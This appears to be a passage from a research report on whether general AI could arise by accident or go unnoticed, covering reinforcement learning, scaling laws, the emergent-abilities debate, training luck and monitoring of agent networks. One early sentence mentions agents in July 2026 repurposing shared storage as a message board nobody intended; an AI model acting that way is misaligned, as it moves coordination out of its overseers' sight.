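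Developers' next step was much less accidental. Chen and colleagues had already found how much checking answers helps. An improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, but with 100 attempts at each, it produced at least one working program for 77.5% of them. Reinforcement learning can use those rare successes. The model writes many worked solutions, a computer checks the results, and training makes the reasoning behind the correct ones more likely.

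By 2024 developers were applying this method to mathematics and programming. OpenAI's o3 learned to reason at length this way. The method also works for agents, because a computer can check the state of a program after a hundred actions as easily as after one. But developers have to collect the problems, build the checks and pay for millions of attempts, and they do that only because they want a model that is better at solving problems.

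Unplanned behaviour continued, though. The agents that turned a shared storage area into a message board in July 2026 used skills their developers had wanted them to have, but for a purpose nobody had intended.

### Where the ingredients came from

If today's systems were mainly recombined NLP, most of their important parts should come from research on language. This is easy to check for the transformer, because Vaswani and colleagues credit their sources carefully. The other ingredients came later.

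| Ingredient | What it does | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Lets each word draw information from others | Machine translation |
| Word pieces | Split rare words into familiar parts | Machine translation |
| Next-word prediction | Supplies the main training task | Language modelling, a branch of NLP |
| Shortcut connections | Carry numbers past a layer, which makes networks with many layers easier to train | Image recognition |
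| Layer normalisation and the Adam method | Keep the numbers in a workable range and adjust the parameters | General research on neural networks |
| Reinforcement learning | Makes successful attempts more likely | Largely games and control |
| Graphics chips | Do a great many simple calculations at once | Hardware, originally for computer graphics |

Three of the seven come from NLP, and they are central. In design, GPT-2 and GPT-3 were mainly recombinations of language methods. Their makers changed little about the transformer except its size, its training text and some details such as where the normalisation goes.

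This is harder to say of a system from 2026. Many current models also learn from images, and much of their skill at mathematics and programming comes from training with rewards. They also depend on computing power unavailable to language researchers in 2014. Recombining every language method from that year on the computers of the time would not have produced anything like them.

### Has general intelligence arrived?

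If these systems are not yet generally intelligent, their history shows that general abilities can appear by accident, but not that strong AI can. People disagree about whether the systems are generally intelligent partly because they use different standards. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, and later OpenAI, have claimed that the AGI era has begun.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games strengthen that claim. But the proof did not persuade Yann LeCun, and the benchmark's organisers don't call Astra an AGI.

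In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) draw on psychology and research on animals to argue that people's greatest achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories, need invention, complex inference, a body and self-awareness as well as language. They think chatbots are currently limited because they lack a body and, apparently, awareness.

Neither of those is part of strong AI as this report defines it, so by that definition their argument would put chatbots very close to general intelligence already. But the argument may overrate chatbots, because they ask which broad ingredients a chatbot has and not whether it has enough of each. In 2025, GPT-5 could draw complicated inferences but scored zero for storing new long-term memories on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

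Proofs and puzzles also have definite right answers, so developers can easily build rewards for them. Success at them is therefore weaker evidence that AI can do work such as running a school. It is fair to say that, at the end of 2026, language-based AI can do a very wide range of mental tasks, some better than almost anyone, and that its limited ability to keep learning on the job is the most serious reason not to call it strong AI.

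### How much of it was an accident

The best case for calling this history an accident starts with the parts, which people made for other purposes. The inventors of attention wanted to translate long sentences, and engineers first developed graphics chips to draw pictures. Millions of people supplied the training text while arguing, joking and recommending articles to one another. Radford and colleagues end the GPT-2 paper by thanking everyone who wrote the text, shared the links and voted for them, though hardly any of these contributors can have known they were helping to build an AI.

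But most inventions use parts that people made for other purposes. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had bicycle chains and a petrol engine, and they built it intending to fly. Whether an invention was an accident depends more on whether the people who put the parts together wanted the result.

OpenAI's 2018 charter committed the company to trying to build safe and beneficial AGI. GPT-2's makers stated before their experiments what they hoped a large language model would learn. By the time of GPT-3, the company had $1 billion in funding from Microsoft. Havlík calls such networks "a targeted effort", which seems right for everything from GPT-2 onwards.

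The same abilities might still have appeared if nobody had wanted them. Language models had ordinary uses, and in 2020 a system similar to GPT-3 was already helping Google's search engine answer queries. A company that enlarged such a model only to improve search might well have found that it could also add numbers and write short pieces of code. It seems a big company could easily have produced GPT-2's abilities by accident in this way, since the model was not especially large by such a company's standards.

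Producing GPT-3's abilities by accident would have cost more. A search company would have needed a reason to train a model ten times larger than any before it, even though the gain in search quality might have been small. It is even harder to imagine the later training on mathematics, programming and long series of actions as a side effect of improving search, though a company selling a programming assistant could have had its own reasons to do much of it.

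The case for an accident of understanding is much stronger than the case for an accident of aim, because engineers still mostly can't explain how a trained network produces its answers. Havlík mentions an experiment showing that changing a single parameter by about one ten-billionth before training can alter the finished network as much as starting again with different random numbers. Networks from different starting points usually perform about equally well, so this sensitivity doesn't make success a matter of luck, but the detailed workings of any one network depend on causes too small for anyone to follow.

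The people who built today's language-based AI were fairly good at predicting that new abilities would appear, but much worse at predicting which ones and when. OpenAI's researchers correctly expected larger models to do more tasks. But they did not expect GPT-2 to learn French from the few examples in its training data, and they found out from a stranger that GPT-3 could build websites. Even after years of such surprises, o3's results were far better than Chollet had thought likely.

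## Would it be foreseen or noticed?

People are much better at predicting overall progress than at predicting a particular ability or detecting one that a system already has.

### Predicting overall progress

Researchers predict overall progress with scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's loss to its size and its training data. The Chinchilla formula is an example. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. With the best choice, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, explain, the avoidable part of the loss falls as a power of the computation C:

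avoidable loss ∝ C^(−ab/(a + b))

Here a and b are the exponents for parameters and data, which are 0.34 and 0.28 in the Chinchilla formula. The combined exponent is therefore about −0.15, so ten times as much computation removes about 30% of the avoidable loss.

The loss follows such laws over many orders of magnitude, but researchers can easily get the details wrong. The first influential study, in 2020, concluded that models should grow much faster than their training data. As a result, developers trained GPT-3 and other early models on too little text. In 2022 the Chinchilla paper found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate.

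Lourie and colleagues blame many of the failures of small experiments on careless choices of training settings. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law. With 64 they saw one, and with 256 it accurately predicted the loss of larger models. They still warn that small errors add up when people extend a law to much larger sizes.

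A developer could forecast a model's loss perfectly and still not know what the model will be able to do. According to research that Lourie and colleagues rely on, two models trained on the same data to the same loss have much the same abilities. This would let a developer predict that two such models will be equally capable, but not what either will be able to do.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used test scores instead of loss, collecting results for about 7,000 versions of language models on six tests. For each amount of computation, they estimated a score that only the top 2% of models should beat, then checked whether estimates from older models held for newer ones. The estimates held to within two percentage points on four of the tests. In mathematics, newer models beat the estimates more often than expected,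 probably because developers had found better ways to train for it. The check covered only amounts of computation that older models had used, so it is weak evidence that anyone can predict the scores of models larger than any that exist.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Although the loss falls smoothly, some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues argue in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that nobody could have predicted these abilities just by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. On tasks such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, models scored close to zero or no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then did much better.

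GPT-3's results on a test called Word in Context misled experts. The test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be the cause, because the model processes text in only one direction. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing with the same basic design and 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3.

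In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long (tokens are the pieces into which a model divides text), and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power:

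| Accuracy per token | Tokens right, on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

The model gets steadily better at choosing tokens, but someone who looks only at the last column sees almost no ability and then a sudden jump. A short test makes the jump look even more sudden, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

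Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps became gradual improvements. When they added more questions, even the smallest models scored better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The researchers also made an ability "emerge" in a simple network that reconstructs pictures, by counting a picture as a success only if its error was below a cutoff they had chosen.

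This is a strong reply to the idea that abilities come from nowhere, but it leaves much of that idea unrefuted. Schaeffer and colleagues say only that some of the claimed abilities are mirages. People also often need the whole answer to be correct, because a bank transfer with nine out of ten digits right goes to the wrong account. So a gradual improvement in per-token accuracy can still suddenly make a model useful for something, and nobody will foresee this unless they have been measuring that accuracy.

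Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that results on two broad knowledge exams improved only after the loss fell below a certain level, even when the researchers measured the probability a model assigned to the right answer. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists other such jumps, including in a kind of arithmetic with remainders and in translation from French. It also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues identified jumps. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would not have counted as a jump under their threshold.

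Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object that a surprising jump in a score is not what complexity scientists mean by emergence. Water consists of molecules, but an engineer can predict how it will flow from properties such as its pressure, without tracking any of them. Emergence in this sense requires a new and simpler description that still predicts what the system will do. For a language model, Krakauer and colleagues want evidence of this inside the network. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

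- the system organises itself differently as it grows;
- it changes state rapidly, as water does when it freezes;
- it forms and uses compressed internal representations;
- it finds a new set of basic elements for encoding what it learns;
- it can use what it learned on one task to do others.

They also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which is the ability to solve many kinds of problem with a few adaptable ideas. A calculator is very capable, but it can't adapt its rules to a new kind of problem. They think language models have shown emergent capability at best. Their standard for intelligence is stricter than the one for strong AI, because a machine could do most of what people can by accumulating a vast number of separate methods. Their account is still useful for forecasting because it doesn't require a sudden change, and someone who waits for a jump in a score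 could miss an important change inside the model.

### Luck in training

Developers usually train only one model of each size, so they can't tell whether an ability appeared because the model was bigger or because they were lucky. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated the same training many times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the network's initial parameters and the order of its training examples.

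In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that could not. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size.

A gradual change like this can look sudden to a developer. Suppose half of medium-sized models learn an ability and 80% of large ones do. A developer who trains one of each has a 40% chance of seeing the medium one fail and the large one succeed, which looks like a threshold, and a 10% chance of seeing the reverse.

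The researchers found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a real language model with half a billion parameters. Training it from scratch many times would have cost too much, so 80 times they reset its last layers to random values and trained it further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of models scored near zero and another scored at least 25%, which is what guessing among four options would score. A model three times as large scored about 25% or better every time. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of correct answers, so an all-or-nothing scoring rule can't be the whole explanation.

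They also trained small models to turn sentences into questions. Most of the six-layer models learned the rule that turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Others, after the same training, learned to move the first auxiliary verb, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined when abilities appear during training, using ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The models learned to continue a repeated sequence at unpredictable times. Some of the smaller models never learned to do it, but all of the models at the two largest sizes did.

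The ability appeared abruptly, when a model learned which earlier words to attend to. The researchers copied 16 of the new attention patterns into the version they had saved just before the jump, and this alone gave that version most of the ability. They could therefore explain the jump after it had happened, but this doesn't show that they could have predicted when it would happen.

All these models are tiny by current standards, and the larger ones succeeded more reliably. Luck probably matters most for abilities that a model is only just big enough to learn. The first strong AI might well depend on such abilities. If so, two companies could use the same training method and only one of them produce a strong AI.

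### Forecasting an ability that someone has named

A model's particular abilities are harder to forecast than its loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped, varied erratically, showed no trend or fell as the loss improved.

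Small changes in procedure could alter the pattern. Two groups of researchers trained models on the same collection of text and gave them the same common-sense test. One group's scores followed a neat curve, while the other's rose and fell. The groups used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe a newer method in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They give a model an expert's worked solution and measure the probability it assigns to each successive word. A model that can't yet solve an Olympiad problem may still assign a high probability to the crucial step, given the preceding lines. Forecasters can therefore measure progress while the model's test score is still close to zero.

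Patel and colleagues used such measures to forecast a model's accuracy later in training, over an 18-fold range of computation, with about half the error of existing methods. They also ranked 18 finished models on difficult tests that they had not used to develop the ranking. On a scale where 1 means the right order and 0 means no relation to it, their ranking averaged 0.81 and a ranking by loss on general text averaged 0.36. Loss probably did badly because the models came from different developers and had trained on different data, so equal loss did not imply equal ability.

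This is an improvement, but it works only for abilities that someone has thought of, so it is least useful to the people most likely to create a strong AI by accident. A company that wants a better shopping assistant, for example, has no reason to collect worked solutions in physics or law, so it would get no warning that its next model will be good at those subjects.

### Abilities that nobody has looked for

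An ability can stay hidden in a finished system until someone finds the right prompt, tool or test. For example, existing models gave better answers when asked to reason step by step. A model that can write a good physics simulation but can't run it may seem bad at physics until someone gives it a way to run its code.

Tests can also miss abilities that a system has. The Qwen models that scored near zero did much worse than guessing because they failed to give their answers in the required form, so their scores were poor evidence of what they knew.

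Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, warn that a model's makers and users may not know everything it can do. Their example is AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that used a customised version of GPT-3 to write its stories. Players found that certain prompts let them use GPT-3's other abilities. OpenAI already knew a good deal about GPT-3, so the players hadn't discovered an unknown system. But anyone who played the game as intended could easily have thought it only told stories.

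A single ability is much easier to overlook than general intelligence. Someone has to ask a model for a website to find out that it can build one, but a machine that can do most mental tasks would show something unusual in its responses to many ordinary requests. Such a machine could go unnoticed only if people had few chances to make those requests.

### Recognising a patchwork

If general intelligence first appeared in a network of agents, there would be no single model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, in enough areas of thinking to count as general. They propose tracking three things:

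- the difficulty of the hardest tasks that the best teams of agents can complete;
- how quickly new collaborations between agents produce new kinds of ability;
- whether some agents form stable groups that exchange a lot of information, which might act as lasting "intelligence cores".

These are sensible signs to watch for, but each would be hard to interpret. To show that no member could do a task alone, testers would have to try each member on every task, which means 100,000 trials for 200 agents and 500 tasks. A dense group of agents might also just be a busy payment service.

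Tomašev and colleagues want agents to work in a controlled market, where each has a permanent identity and the system keeps records that nobody can alter. These records would make the monitoring practical. But on the open internet, the agents might belong to hundreds of companies, none of which could see the whole network.

A patchwork might also have no clear moment of arrival. If someone installed a much better orchestrator, observers could date the change, but a network could also improve gradually. If its success rate across a wide range of tasks rose by one percentage point a month, people who set the threshold for general intelligence at 80% would date its arrival ten months earlier than people who set it at 90%. Nothing unusual would happen in either month. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend tracking how fast the network's abilities are growing as well as whether it has passed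 a threshold.

### How long could it go unnoticed?

A company could in principle own a general system without knowing it. For example, a system built to sort customers' emails into "billing", "delivery" and "other" would label a physics problem "other", and nobody would find out that the system could have solved it.

Broad abilities have so far required expensive training, which makes a strong AI unlikely to arise unnoticed. A company that pays for such training usually hopes to sell the model as widely as possible, so it has good reason to find out what the model can do. Cheap combinations of finished models are harder to keep track of. A small team can build one for a narrow purpose and may have neither the money nor a reason to test it on anything else.

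Testing helps if it covers more than the product's purpose. A developer that routinely tests mathematics, planning, law and programming would probably notice most new abilities within days, but a company that measures only sales would not. Engineers who test each part separately can also miss an ability that appears only when they connect the parts. Testing whether a system can learn a job over six months, as a new employee does, takes six months. Since a limited ability to keep learning is the most serious gap in current systems, a general system could exist for about six months before its makers had good evidence that it was general.

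Wide use can reveal some abilities that testing misses. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 would reveal an ability. A team that tries 1,000 prompts at random has about a 1% chance of finding it. Users who enter a million prompts will almost certainly trigger it, although one of them still has to recognise it. But if the system only takes in a customer's email and only outputs a label, a million users may learn no more about its abilities than ten users would.

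It therefore seems unlikely that a strong AI could work as a popular chatbot for years without its makers realising it was at least unusually capable. It could plausibly go unrecognised for weeks or months if it was unreleased or used only through a narrow interface, and perhaps for longer in a network that nobody oversees. Its makers might also know all its abilities and still not call it a strong AI, because people already disagree about whether current systems are general enough.
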